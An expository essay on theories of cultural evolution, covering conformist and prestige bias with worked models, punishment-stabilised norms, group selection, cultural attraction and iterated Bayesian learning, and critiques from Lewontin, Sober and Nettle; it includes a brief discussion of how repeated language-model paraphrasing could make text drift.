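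For most of the past 10,000 years, rapid cultural change seems to have increased natural selection. Culture may still evolve faster than biology, as Perreault's comparison of artefacts and animals suggests, but this finding counts against the idea that faster cultural change must stop genetic adaptation. The ancient DNA can't show how modern medicine affects selection, because most of it comes from people who lived long before antibiotics or caesarean sections that mothers usually survived. Directional selection also accounted for only about 2% of all the changes in how common genetic variants were. The rest came mostly from migration, chance and other processes.

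### Whom and what people copy

Dual inheritance theorists explain cultural change through learning biases, the preferences behind what Boyd and Richerson call biased transmission. A content bias favours a variant because of its own features. For example, people may remember a story about a neighbour's affair better than one about the neighbour's drains. A payoff bias favours a variant because of the results it brings, as when a cook copies a soup because guests ask for a second bowl.

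Prestige bias means learning from people whom others admire. Henrich and the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White proposed that learners defer to skilled people partly in exchange for being able to stay close enough to learn from them. Learners often can't tell which habits made a person successful, so they copy many of them. A famous cook's admirers, for example, may adopt both her knives and her political opinions. Boyd and Richerson showed that prestige bias can also produce runaway displays, as when the rich build ever larger mansions. Mesoudi compares these displays to peacocks' tails.

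Learners with a conformist bias adopt the majority's behavior more often than they would by copying people at random. If 70% of a town's cooks use lemon, someone who copies a cook at random has a 70% chance of using it. A conformist learner's chance is higher, so the majority grows.

The most famous experiment on conformity did not test whether people adopt a majority's answer with a probability higher than the majority's share of the group. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Solomon Asch asked 123 college students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Each sat in a group whose other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials those members all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The students went along with them in 37% of these trials, though people judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave in. Because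 the majority was unanimous, its share was already 100%, and no student could adopt its answer with a higher probability. Because the students answered aloud, some may also have agreed in public while privately trusting their eyes.

Charles Efferson and colleagues (2008), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, designed an experiment to detect conformist bias. Players repeatedly chose between two technologies, one of which paid more on average. One group saw their earnings after each choice. The other group saw only how many of the first group had chosen each technology, and could not win anyone's approval by agreeing. Some of this second group were disproportionately likely to choose the majority's technology, as the theory describes, and they earned considerably more as a result. The rest ignored the majority's choices. A model in which everyone conforms equally is therefore a simplification.

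### How a better variant can lose

Payoff bias and conformist bias can favor opposite choices. Suppose lemon soup is better than vinegar soup, and let *p* be the share of cooks who use lemon. Everyone learns afresh in each round.

A fraction *D* of the learners ask three cooks chosen at random and follow the majority. Each of these learners adopts lemon if all three cooks use it, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The total probability is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which equals *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

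Each of the other learners asks two cooks. If the cooks agree, the learner copies them. If they disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), the learner tastes both soups and chooses lemon with probability (1 + *b*)/2, where *b* is small because the difference between the soups is slight. Lemon's share among these learners is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *b*), which simplifies to *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)*b*.

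Averaging over both kinds of learner, and writing *B* for (1 − *D*)*b*, gives lemon's share in the next round:

*p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)[*B* + *D*(2*p* − 1)]

*B* is lemon's payoff advantage and *D* is the strength of conformity. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes change fastest when the town is evenly divided and stops it when everyone agrees. Lemon gains when the term in square brackets is positive and loses when it is negative. Conformity helps lemon when more than half the town uses it and hurts it when fewer do.

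If *B* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.3, 30% of learners follow the majority of three, and the rest choose lemon four times in seven when they taste both. The bracket, 0.1 + 0.3(2*p* − 1), is zero at a threshold of *p* = 1/3. If lemon starts at 40%, the bracket is 0.04, and lemon rises to just under 41% in the next round and passes 90% after 18 rounds. If it starts at 30%, the bracket is −0.02, and lemon slowly dies out although it is the better soup. A single inventor in a large town would therefore have no chance. In general, the threshold is (1 − *B*/*D*)/2, so it disappears if the payoff advantage is at least as great as the strength of conformity.

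A source that many people hear at once could carry a variant over such a threshold. Suppose lemon is at 20%, and a popular chatbot persuades one in five of the remaining cooks to switch. Lemon's share jumps to 36%, and it then spreads without further help. Vinegar, the worse soup, has a threshold of two thirds, so the chatbot would have to persuade more than 58% of the other cooks to establish it from the same starting point. This illustration uses invented persuasion rates and assumes that people treat the new converts like any other cooks.

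Without conformity, the equation produces an S-shaped curve, in which a new variant spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt it. Many real innovations have spread this way. In 2001 Henrich argued that such curves are evidence that people learn selectively from each other, because individual learning from the environment would not produce them. *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) reports an objection by the philosopher Tim Lewens that Henrich's definition of environmental learning includes learning from one's social surroundings, so it overlaps with selective learning from other people and could produce an S-shaped curve too. The shape of an adoption curve is therefore weak evidence about how people learn.

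Conformity also explains how, in Henrich and Boyd's account, a custom can persist without accurate copying. Suppose 95% of cooks use lemon, and learners mistake one flavour for the other one time in ten. If each learner copies a single cook, the share falls to 86% in one round and eventually to half. If each learner instead asks three cooks and follows the apparent majority, most of the mistakes cancel out, and the share settles at about 94%. The same process would preserve a useless custom just as well, because learners follow the majority whether or not the custom does any good.

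### How punishment stabilises norms

Some shared habits last because people penalise anyone who breaks them. Boyd and Richerson (1992) analysed this and put their result in the paper's title, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

A village might require everybody to wear a heavy wool coat to the midsummer fair. The discomfort makes each wearer 1 unit worse off, but anyone who comes without a coat is 5 units worse off because the neighbours refuse to trade with them. A selfish villager therefore wears the coat, even though it does nobody any good, because the choice depends only on these two losses and not on any benefit to the group. If the norm were instead to spend a day repairing the harbour wall, and the losses were the same, villagers would comply for the same reason.

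It is harder to explain why anybody punishes, since a villager who refuses to trade loses the benefits of trading and could leave the punishing to others. In one version of Boyd and Richerson's model, people also punish those who fail to punish, which keeps the norm stable if the penalty is large enough. A second solution relies on punishment rarely being needed when nearly everybody complies. If one villager in fifty forgets the coat, and punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 unit, being a punisher lowers it by only 0.02 on average. Henrich and Boyd showed in 2001 that weak conformist bias can outweigh such a small disadvantage. In the equation above, if punishing has a payoff advantage *B* of −0.02 and almost everyone punishes, any *D* greater than 0.02 will preserve the habit of punishing.

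Foot-binding in China shows how harmful a stable norm can be. A daughter with unbound feet might not find a husband, so few families could risk stopping alone. The political scientist Gerry Mackie describes in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) how reformers persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero by 1919. We would expect a slow decline followed by a collapse if the norm had a threshold, though the pledges were not the only pressure on it.

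The 1992 model is better at explaining why norms last than how they begin. The first person to punish people for not wearing coats would have a whole village to punish and would gain nothing from it. The model does not require the punishers to be human, so it could also apply to AI agents that can penalise one another.

### Competition between groups

If punishment can stabilise almost any norm, something else has to explain why so many norms are useful. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that competition between groups explains much of this. A village with a norm of repairing its harbour wall will probably prosper more than one with a norm of wearing wool coats in June. Its norms may then spread because it defeats the other village, attracts its young people, or is imitated by it. This process is called cultural group selection, and its supporters use it to explain why people cooperate so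 much with unrelated strangers.

Evolutionary biologists usually reject explanations based on group selection. Within any group, individuals who benefit from cooperation without contributing do better than those who contribute, so selfish genes spread. Migration also mixes the groups, which leaves little difference between them for selection to act on. Supporters of cultural group selection reply that norms avoid both problems. Where people punish shirkers, shirking brings no advantage, and newcomers have good reason to adopt the local rules, so groups stay different. Competition between groups then affects only which of several stable norms spread, and it does not have to overcome individual self-interest.

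There is some evidence that groups differ enough in their culture for this to work. Adrian Bell and colleagues (2009) compared neighbouring countries in *Culture Rather Than Genes Provides Greater Scope for the Evolution of Large-Scale Human Prosociality*, and found that about 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values lay between countries, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. But survey answers are not the same as norms that people enforce, and a difference between countries may reflect wealth or government rather than what people learned from one another.

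Competition by conquest seems to be slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated from ethnographic records of New Guinea that between about 2% and 31% of groups died out in each generation, depending on the region. They calculated that at those rates a useful norm would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. A process this slow could explain the rise of large societies, but changes within a lifetime would have to come from imitation or migration.

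The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, objects that groups don't copy themselves with small random changes, as organisms do, so the comparison with natural selection explains little. This is a good objection to a literal reading of the comparison, but a weaker one to the claim that people copy the customs of richer neighbours, because such copying doesn't require groups to reproduce.

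Daniel Smith (2020), in *Cultural Group Selection and Human Cooperation*, raises a more serious difficulty. He accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people adopt their group's norms as uncritically as they do in the models. He argues that people dispute rules, redesign them and try to bend them in their own favour. Because a person's fortunes often depend on those of the group, self-interested people may create useful norms on purpose, especially during a conflict. If so, much of the selection happens within groups, before they compete with each other. Supporters can plausibly answer that people are poor at foreseeing the long-term effects of, say, a marriage rule, but this has to be shown case by case.

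Religion is one such case. A prominent theory holds that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped groups cooperate and so grow. Nichols and colleagues find the evidence mixed. In early experiments, reminding people of religion made them more generous to strangers, but several attempts to repeat such results failed. Later experiments in a range of societies support a link between cooperation and belief in supernatural punishment. It remains unclear whether the belief helped produce complex societies. Researchers also define these gods inconsistently. Some count any creator god, while others count only gods who care about cooperation, which builds the conclusion into the definition.

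Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew (2020) tested the theory more directly in Kenya. For *Human Large-Scale Cooperation as a Product of Competition Between Cultural Groups*, they interviewed 759 people from nine clans belonging to four herding peoples. If competition between cultural groups had shaped cooperation, people should be more willing to cooperate with groups whose norms resemble their own, and the study found that they were. But this result would also be expected if people simply find it easier to trust those whose rules they understand.

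## The view that ideas are rebuilt, not copied

Conformity can preserve a custom even when people copy it carelessly. In the 1990s the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed a different explanation of why traditions last. He argued that people rarely copy ideas. Instead, they see or hear part of what someone else has in mind and rebuild the rest from what they already know and want. Because people have similar minds and often live in similar surroundings, they tend to rebuild much the same thing. Sperber developed this view, called cultural attraction theory, with Nicolas Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips, Olivier Morin and others.

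### Rebuilding from partial evidence

Claidière and colleagues distinguish copying from reconstruction using the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes may well write it correctly, because she recognises the word and writes the spelling she knows. If she copied each letter instead, she would keep the error, and so would anyone who copied her notes, much as cells preserve a mutation. Reconstruction removes the error in one step, even though the student has only one source and no majority to follow.

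The meaning of a word cannot be copied, because nobody can observe it. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but when an adult looks at a terrier and says "what a nice dog!", the child has to infer that the adult means the terrier, and then work out that the word also covers other dogs but not cats. Similarly, human eyesight makes a certain red stand out, so children settle on it as the typical red even if the examples they saw were slightly different. No particular crimson or indigo stands out in this way, and people's ideas of those colours vary more.

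Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares human imitation to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the latest copy, the page eventually turns black, and from then on the machine copies it perfectly. Someone who first saw the machine then would think it worked properly. Morin suggests that people may similarly look like born imitators because the traditions we see around us are the ones that already suit our minds.

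Transmission can still be accurate under this theory. Medieval scribes often changed a word because they thought an earlier scribe had got it wrong. These changes sometimes restored the original and sometimes introduced a new error. Morin notes that a large share of the mistakes scholars find in old manuscripts began as corrections or reinterpretations.

### What an attractor is

A cultural attractor is a form around which people's versions of an idea tend to cluster. The attractor for "Little Red Riding Hood" is an abstraction from all the tellings rather than any single telling. In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018) compare an attractor to life expectancy, which summarises how long many people live but doesn't cause their deaths.

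This definition can be called circular, a criticism also made of memetics. If attractors are just the forms people converge on, saying that people converge on them explains nothing. Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that the explanation has to come from "factors of attraction", causes that researchers can identify without knowing which form became common. Morin's study of portraits is an example. Psychologists had already shown that a face looking straight at us attracts more attention than one looking away. Morin therefore expected that where custom left painters free to choose, more sitters would come to face the viewer. He found this gradual trend in both Renaissance Europe and Korea under the Joseon dynasty.

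Factors of attraction can also lie outside the mind. A stew recipe may change to suit local ingredients, and writing can preserve a story that is too hard to remember. But most published examples concern universal features of the mind, as Scott-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, which helps explain why critics often think the theory is only about psychology.

### Two variants without selection

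Claidière and colleagues represent these processes in tables called evolutionary causal matrices. Each cell shows how many items of one type, on average, an item of another type leads to in the next round. Their example of the two pronunciations of "data" includes differences in how much speech each one prompted. A simpler case leaves these differences out.

Suppose the villain in a folk tale is a wolf in one version and a bear in another, and each telling leads to exactly one new telling. People who hear the wolf version retell it with a bear 10% of the time, perhaps because they misremember the animal. People who hear the bear version retell it with a wolf 30% of the time, because wolves are more familiar villains.

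| | Retold as A | Retold as B |
|---|---|---|
| Each telling of A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Each telling of B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row adds up to 1, so neither version produces more retellings than the other, and there is no selection. If *a* is the share of tellings that are version A, its share in the next round is:

*a*′ = 0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.6*a*

The share stops changing at *a* = 0.75. At that point, 75 out of 100 tellings are of A, and 10% of these (7.5 on average) turn into B. The other 25 are of B, and 30% of these (also 7.5) turn into A.

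The wolf's share approaches 75% from any starting point. Subtracting 0.75 from both sides gives *a*′ − 0.75 = 0.6(*a* − 0.75), so the distance from 75% shrinks by 40% in every round. The share rises to 30%, 48%, 59% and 65% if everyone begins with the bear, and falls to 90%, 84% and 80% if everyone begins with the wolf. After ten rounds it is within half a percentage point of 75% in both cases.

More accurate copying would delay this outcome without changing it. If the rates of change were 1% and 3%, the wolf's share would still settle at 75%, but it would take about 17 rounds to get halfway there. A folklorist who counted versions each year would eventually find stable proportions of wolves and bears, even though individual lines of retelling would keep switching between them. At the original rates, about two thirds of the lines that start with a wolf would switch to a bear at least once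 within ten retellings.

A matrix can also describe how a tale spreads when no telling leads directly to another. In an example from Claidière and colleagues, each person who remembers a tale tells it to six listeners, and a listener has to hear it five times to remember it. Each memory therefore leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new memories, so the tale spreads. Sperber and his colleagues object to treating either the memories or the tellings as the cultural equivalent of genes, because each causes the other.

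Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, finds that the theory's literature uses "attractor" in four senses: a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a point around which versions cluster, a variant that is becoming more common, and the equilibrium at which shares settle. These senses don't always agree. In the wolf and bear example, if 90% of tellings initially feature the wolf, the bear becomes more common and so counts as an attractor in the third sense, even though people are more likely to turn bears into wolves than the reverse. The first sense is the most useful for explaining change, because it concerns what learners do, while the other three describe possible results.

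### Why a chain of learners ends at its prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved a more general result about reconstruction. It studied iterated learning, in which a learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and then produces utterances for the next learner.

Their learners are Bayesian, meaning that they combine new evidence with a prior, the probability they gave each language before hearing anything. Writing *h* for a language and *d* for the data, or utterances, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability, called the posterior:

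P(*h*|*d*) = P(*d*|*h*)P(*h*) / P(*d*)

P(*d*|*h*) is the chance that a speaker of *h* would produce those utterances, and P(*d*) is the chance of hearing them averaged over all languages, weighted by their prior probabilities. The learner then samples from the posterior, so if she thinks a language is 70% likely, she adopts it 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain of learners grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

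The proof first shows that a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Suppose a learner speaks each language with its prior probability. The next learner hears *d* with probability P(*d*), and her chance of adopting *h* is the sum of P(*h*|*d*)P(*d*) over all possible data. By Bayes' rule, this equals the sum of P(*d*|*h*)P(*h*). The probabilities P(*d*|*h*) add up to 1, because a speaker of *h* must produce something, so the total is P(*h*). The proof then applies a standard theorem about Markov chains, which are processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. The theorem guarantees that the chain approaches the prior from any starting point, provided that it can eventually get from any language to any other and does not just cycle.

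Intuitively, the first speaker's language is a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects the result again with every new learner.

Suppose there are two languages, and learners give language 1 a prior probability of 0.8 and language 2 a prior of 0.2. Each language has its own signal. Speakers produce their own language's signal 90% of the time and the other language's signal by mistake 10% of the time. Each learner hears only one signal.

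A learner who hears signal 1 gives language 1 a probability of (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973. A learner who hears signal 2 gives language 1 a probability of (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26, or about 0.308. She adopts language 1 almost a third of the time even after hearing the signal for language 2.

If the previous speaker used language 1, the next learner adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.906. If the previous speaker used language 2, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374. This gives a two-variant matrix like the one for the folk tale, in which language 1 turns into language 2 about 9.4% of the time and language 2 turns into language 1 about 37.4% of the time. The probability of language 1 therefore settles at 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094) = 0.8, which is its prior probability. If the first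 speaker uses language 2, the chances that the next five learners speak language 1 are, in order, 37%, 57%, 68%, 74% and 77%.

Clearer speech would only slow this down. If mistakes happen 1% of the time, the chain still settles at 0.8, but it takes about 11 learners instead of one to cover half the distance.

### Sampling or choosing the likeliest

The result depends heavily on the assumption that learners sample. Suppose instead that each learner adopts whichever language is most probable. In the same example, a learner who hears signal 1 chooses language 1, and one who hears signal 2 chooses language 2, because the probability of language 1 is then only 0.308. Each language turns into the other 10% of the time, so the chain settles at a probability of 0.5 for each. Any prior for language 1 between 0.5 and 0.9 gives this same result. Above 0.9, learners choose language 1 whatever they hear,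 and language 2 disappears after one step.

Choosing the most likely language can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose that half the time the learner hears something that speakers of both languages would say equally often. She learns nothing from this, so she chooses language 1 because of her prior. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, language 1 then settles at about 92%, even if its prior probability is only 0.6, whereas with samplers it would settle at 60%. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in experiments often match their choices to probabilities, as samplers would. But those experiments cover only certain kinds of task, and people may well choose the most likely option in others.

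The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior and know how often speakers make mistakes. It assumes that each learner learns from one person and has no other evidence, so a belief that people can correct from experience, such as which mushrooms are poisonous, may not drift to the prior. And if speakers never made mistakes and the languages had no utterances in common, the chain would always keep its first language.

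A prior also isn't necessarily innate. Griffiths and Kalish use it to represent everything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, including the limits of memory. *Model 16*, an online tutorial on simulating this kind of learning, adds expectations that people acquire from their culture. Morin notes that each time scribes copied a familiar word, they probably became more likely to "correct" other words to it. The prior would then change as people transmit culture, but the theorem assumes it stays fixed.

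Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues that shows convergence in people. The first participant in each chain learned made-up words randomly paired with shades of colour, and each later participant learned from the previous one's answers. Over 13 steps, the words converged on a division of the colours much like that in real languages. This supports the idea that shared tendencies can create order from a random start, but it does not show how much of the tendency comes from eyesight, because every participant already knew some real colour words.

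### Selection on top of reconstruction

Sperber and others argued that models based on replication were inappropriate, that selective learning could not explain stable traditions, and that it could not produce cumulative improvement. These conclusions threatened dual inheritance theory, and Henrich and Boyd (2002) disputed all three in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*.

One model concerns beliefs about the moon. At one extreme, people think the moon has intentions and feelings, and at the other they think it is a big rock that obeys gravity. Mixed beliefs are less coherent, so anyone who acquires one tends to reconstruct it as the nearer extreme. People are also somewhat more likely to learn from those who think the moon is a rock, perhaps because those people are more successful. If someone starts with a belief close enough to the rock view, everyone eventually adopts that view, even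 if reconstruction favours the other extreme much more strongly. This happens because strong reconstruction quickly leaves almost everyone at one extreme or the other. The population then behaves as if it had two discrete variants, and the slight preference for learning from people who hold the rock view determines which one spreads.

Claidière and Sperber replied in 2007 that Henrich and Boyd's result depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the belief favoured by selection is also an attractor. If people most admired those with a mixed theory of the moon, the population would still end up at whichever extreme the admired mixture leaned towards. The second is that nobody near an extreme can move away from it. If learners sometimes switch sides, the outcome depends on the relative strength of selection and reconstruction.

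The folk tale illustrates the second point. Suppose audiences enjoy the bear so much that each telling of version B leads to two new tellings, while each telling of A still leads to one. If the rates of misremembering stay the same, each telling of B leads to 0.6 tellings of A and 1.4 of B. Selection alone would eliminate the wolf, and reconstruction alone would give it 75% of the tellings. Together they give it 50%. If 50 of 100 tellings are of A, they lead to 45 of A and 5 of B. The 50 tellings of B lead to 30 of A and 70 of B, so there are 75 new tellings of each version. Henrich and Boyd showed that selection can work on reconstructed ideas, but it doesn't always determine the result.

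### How much of the dispute is verbal

Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that much of the disagreement comes from using "attraction" in two senses. The extended sense covers any cultural change that has a direction, including change due to conformity or prestige. In this sense, attraction theory adds little to what Boyd and Richerson had already said. The narrow sense means only that people transform what they learn, which Acerbi and Mesoudi regard as identical to Boyd and Richerson's guided variation. Narrow attraction does differ from selection, because selection requires existing differences, while transformation can change a population in which everyone starts out doing the same thing.

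Morin rejects the comparison with guided variation, because in that model people first copy something faithfully and then improve it on their own. The scribes did both at once, using what they knew to decipher the manuscript. Buskell likewise distinguishes changing an idea after learning it from changing it while learning it. The distinction matters to a psychologist studying how learning works, but much less to someone predicting how common each variant will be, since both processes can produce the same matrix.

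Whether an idea counts as copied or rebuilt also depends on the level of detail examined. People retelling "Cinderella" usually copy the plot but rebuild the sentences. Morin concedes that his portrait data have this problem. Individual painters did not change their habits as they aged. The trend came from younger painters, who may have copied the more popular portraits, which would be selection, or altered their teachers' style, which would be reconstruction. The data fit both explanations.

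Experiments can separate selection from attraction. Eriksson and Coultas tested whether disgusting details help urban legends spread. When participants retold stories from memory, the more disgusting material survived better. When they could only choose which stories to pass on unchanged, the more disgusting material again did better, and the least disgusting material disappeared. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this the only study they know of that explicitly compared selection and attraction. Because both worked in the same direction, the study could not show which would have the stronger effect if they worked in opposite directions.

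The balance between copying and rebuilding probably differs between kinds of culture. Parents usually choose a baby's name from existing ones and pass it on unchanged. Someone who gets one of the ten steps in a Windsor knot wrong will probably end up with a tangle and won't know which step to fix, so close copying is the best strategy. Online sharing copies a post exactly, but when users had to copy and paste a message by hand, Adamic and colleagues found a mutation rate of 11%. Some of the changes suited the politics of the person posting, as when conservatives turned a complaint about unaffordable health insurance into one about government involvement. The general dispute is therefore partly about words, but whether people copy or rebuild a particular tradition is a factual question, and the answer affects what would make the tradition change.

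### Hybrid explanations

Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, argues that attraction and selection can be parts of one explanation, as development and natural selection are in biology. The way bodies develop makes some variations much more likely than others, and natural selection can act only on those that arise. Similarly, attraction helps to explain which new ideas people are likely to produce, and selection can help to explain which become common.

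In Lewens's example of a ship's compass, design B is better than design A and also easier to work out by looking at it. Many people can therefore build B without copying anyone step by step, which makes B an attractor. A still better design, C, is easier to invent for someone who knows how to build B. If each builder of B has a one in 1,000 chance of inventing C in a given year, ten builders have about a 1% chance that year, and 1,000 builders have a 63% chance. Attraction makes B common, and having many builders makes further improvement likely. Selection plays the same role in explaining complex organs. The argument depends on the better design being easier to understand, and Lewens acknowledges that it is often harder.

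He also describes a case in which an inventor improved on other people's work without needing any improved version to become common first. In 1875 Thomas Edison received a translated report on Philipp Reis's telephone and quickly sketched several alternatives, using a device of his own and an idea from Hermann von Helmholtz. The hybrid account is more convincing than either theory alone for the compass, but Edison's case depends more on what one inventor knew and was trying to do.

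### What the view predicts about paraphrase

When a user asks a chatbot to paraphrase a paragraph, the language model generates new text that fits the original. Where several wordings would fit, the model's training strongly affects which one appears, so it plays a role similar to a learner's prior. If people repeatedly have models summarise, translate and polish the same text, the theorem suggests that it will drift towards the forms the models produce most readily. The author's own choices would influence the first few versions and then fade. Researchers can test this inference with chains of language models, without assuming that the models are exactly Bayesian.

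The theorem assumes that all learners share the same prior. This is less realistic for human culture, where people's priors differ, than for a chain in which the same model does every rewrite, because the "learners" are then nearly identical. The distinction between sampling a hypothesis and choosing the likeliest one also has a counterpart in how a model picks words. It often picks each word by a weighted random draw, but developers can make it favour the most probable words more strongly, which could turn a mild preference for one phrase into near-uniform use of it. The analogy is loose, because picking the next word is not the same as picking a hypothesis about what the author meant.

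People can slow the drift or stop it before it is complete. Suppose a model replaces an unusual phrase with a common one 30% of the time and does the reverse 2% of the time. Repeated paraphrasing would leave the common phrase in about 94% of texts. If a person also edits the text after each paraphrase, switching the phrase 10% of the time in either direction, the common phrase would eventually appear in about 81% of texts after the model's turn and 75% after the person's. These rates are invented, but they show that even editors with no preference of their own can keep an unusual phrase in use. If nobody edits the text and developers train new models on it, rare forms could disappear, which is part of what researchers call model collapse.

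The prediction applies only to rewriting, not to files or posts that people share unchanged. A model may return a bland business email almost word for word, just as Morin's photocopier makes perfect copies of a black page. A better test of how faithfully a model paraphrases would start with text unlike its usual output, such as a story in dialect or an argument that few people make.

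## The view that decisions and power drive cultural change

Some cultural changes happen because somebody with authority decides on them, whatever people have been copying or reconstructing. In an advisory referendum in 1955, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament later decided otherwise, and one morning in September 1967 the whole country switched to the right. Most Swedish cars were imports with the steering wheel on the left, so drivers had a poor view when overtaking. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, suggests that this mismatch helped to bring about the change. The law replaced a practice that nearly everyone followed with one that hardly anyone did, which cannot happen in a model of conformity.

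Sceptics of Darwinian accounts think that much of culture changes through decisions and the exercise of power, and that talk of selection draws attention away from who made the decisions and why.

### Reproduction and power

Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist who wrote one of the standard accounts of what natural selection requires, argued with Joseph Fracchia in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999) that culture has no counterpart of biological reproduction. In the Swedish example, drivers kept to the right in 1967 because of the law, the police, the new road markings and the oncoming traffic. It is hard to say which of these was the parent, and without identifiable parents nobody can count offspring or measure fitness.

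According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fracchia and Lewontin also complained that forcing culture into an evolutionary scheme leaves out the power relations and particular histories that do most to explain it. French schools, for example, once punished children for speaking Breton. A modeller could say that French had higher cultural fitness than Breton and correctly predict Breton's decline, but "higher fitness" would just be another name for the effects of the punishment.

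The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that a general theory of cultural change is compatible with each culture having its own history. Every species has a unique history too, and biologists still explain its adaptations by natural selection. This answers the complaint about history better than the one about power. A modeller can represent power by giving some people more influence than others over what the next generation learns, but needs historical evidence to determine how much influence those people had and how they got it.

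### What makes an idea attractive

In *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, the philosopher Elliott Sober restates an objection from 1991 that applies even to models that work. His main example is the fall in Italian family size from about five children per woman to about two. In parts of Europe, educated women began having smaller families first, and others followed.

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed that this could not have happened if daughters had simply copied their mothers. Suppose that 10 mothers in every 100 have two children and the rest have five. Only 20 of the 470 children come from small families, so if daughters copied their mothers, the custom would shrink from 10% to about 4% in a generation. It would grow only if more than 6% of the daughters of large families chose to have small ones. Women must therefore have learned from people besides their mothers,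 and must have found small families attractive even when few people around them had one.

The result is useful, but as Sober points out, it shows the consequences of the preference but not its cause. It does not explain why educated women came to want fewer children or why poorer women followed them, which historians regard as the difficult questions.

Sober sees some value in the models because they put biological and cultural pressures on the same scale and can expose a historian's mistaken assumption about how a custom would spread. Some object that cultural traits cannot be separated from one another. Sober replies, as defenders of memes do, that biological traits are connected too.

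Biologists also have to look outside the theory of selection to learn why thick fur is an advantage in one place and a burden in another. Cultural evolutionists can similarly turn to psychology, where experiments on disgust or prestige identify causes of attraction independently. But if what people find attractive depends mainly on their own society's history, most of the explanation comes from historical research and not from the model. Sober's objection is therefore stronger against a model of Italian birth rates than against one of urban legends.

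### One theory or many

Biologists can use the same methods to study noses, eyes and foraging because cells copy DNA in the same way whatever it does. Nettle, in *What is cultural evolution like?*, argues that culture rarely works this way, because people usually have opinions about what they pass on and change it to suit themselves. Which side of the road to drive on is an exception, since most drivers want only to do what everyone else does.

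Nettle's example is the cross-country running league in the northeast of England, which has changed a great deal in 120 years. Its runners used to chase "hares" across the fields in a pack and race each other only over the last mile or so. After 1950 they raced from start to finish. Later the league added handicaps for people who had finished near the front, and then divisions with promotion and relegation. The rules look well adapted to keeping both fast and slow runners interested. But the region has only ever had one such league, so no rival set of rules died out. Instead, a committee considers people's complaints at the end of each season and decides what to change.

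The committee also borrows from elsewhere, and the divisions resemble those in football. Women ran two laps and men ran three, and Nettle expected a wider concern with equality to create pressure for both to run the same course. He compares this kind of borrowing to a nose whose length depends on the father's nose and the mother's sense of humour.

Words are closer to the genetic case because people learn most of them young, from their elders, and then keep them. Scientific collaboration is further from it because collaborators keep influencing each other. Nettle concludes that there can be many theories of cultural change, each requiring knowledge of how people learn and alter what is being studied, but no single theory that explains culture the way natural selection explains organisms. This is more persuasive than a flat denial that culture evolves, because it allows for Darwinian models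 working well in some cases and explains why they fail in others.

### Whether choosing is a kind of selection

A Darwinian can reply that the committee does select among the rules its members think of. Nettle grants that this is rather like evolution, except that the losing rules never exist outside the meeting. But if every decision counts as selection, no observation could be evidence against the reply.

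An equation published by George Price in 1970 helps to show when the claim has content. It divides any change in a population's average into two parts. Let *z* be the value of a trait, *w* an individual's number of descendants divided by the average number, and Δ*z* the difference between descendants and their ancestor:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The first part, the covariance, is selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second part, which Nettle calls transformation, is the average amount by which descendants differ from their ancestors.

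Sober mentions two explanations of why businesses tend to maximise profit: managers may learn to do it, or inefficient firms may go bankrupt. Suppose 30 bakeries make a cake for £8 and another 30 make it for £10, for an average of £9. If 15 of the expensive bakeries close, the average falls to £8.67. No surviving bakery has changed, so the fall is due entirely to selection. If all the bakeries stay open and ten of the expensive ones work out for themselves how to make the cake for £8, the average also falls to £8.67, but the fall is due entirely to transformation. Anyone with the bakeries' records could tell which had happened, so in this case the claim that selection was responsible could be shown to be false.

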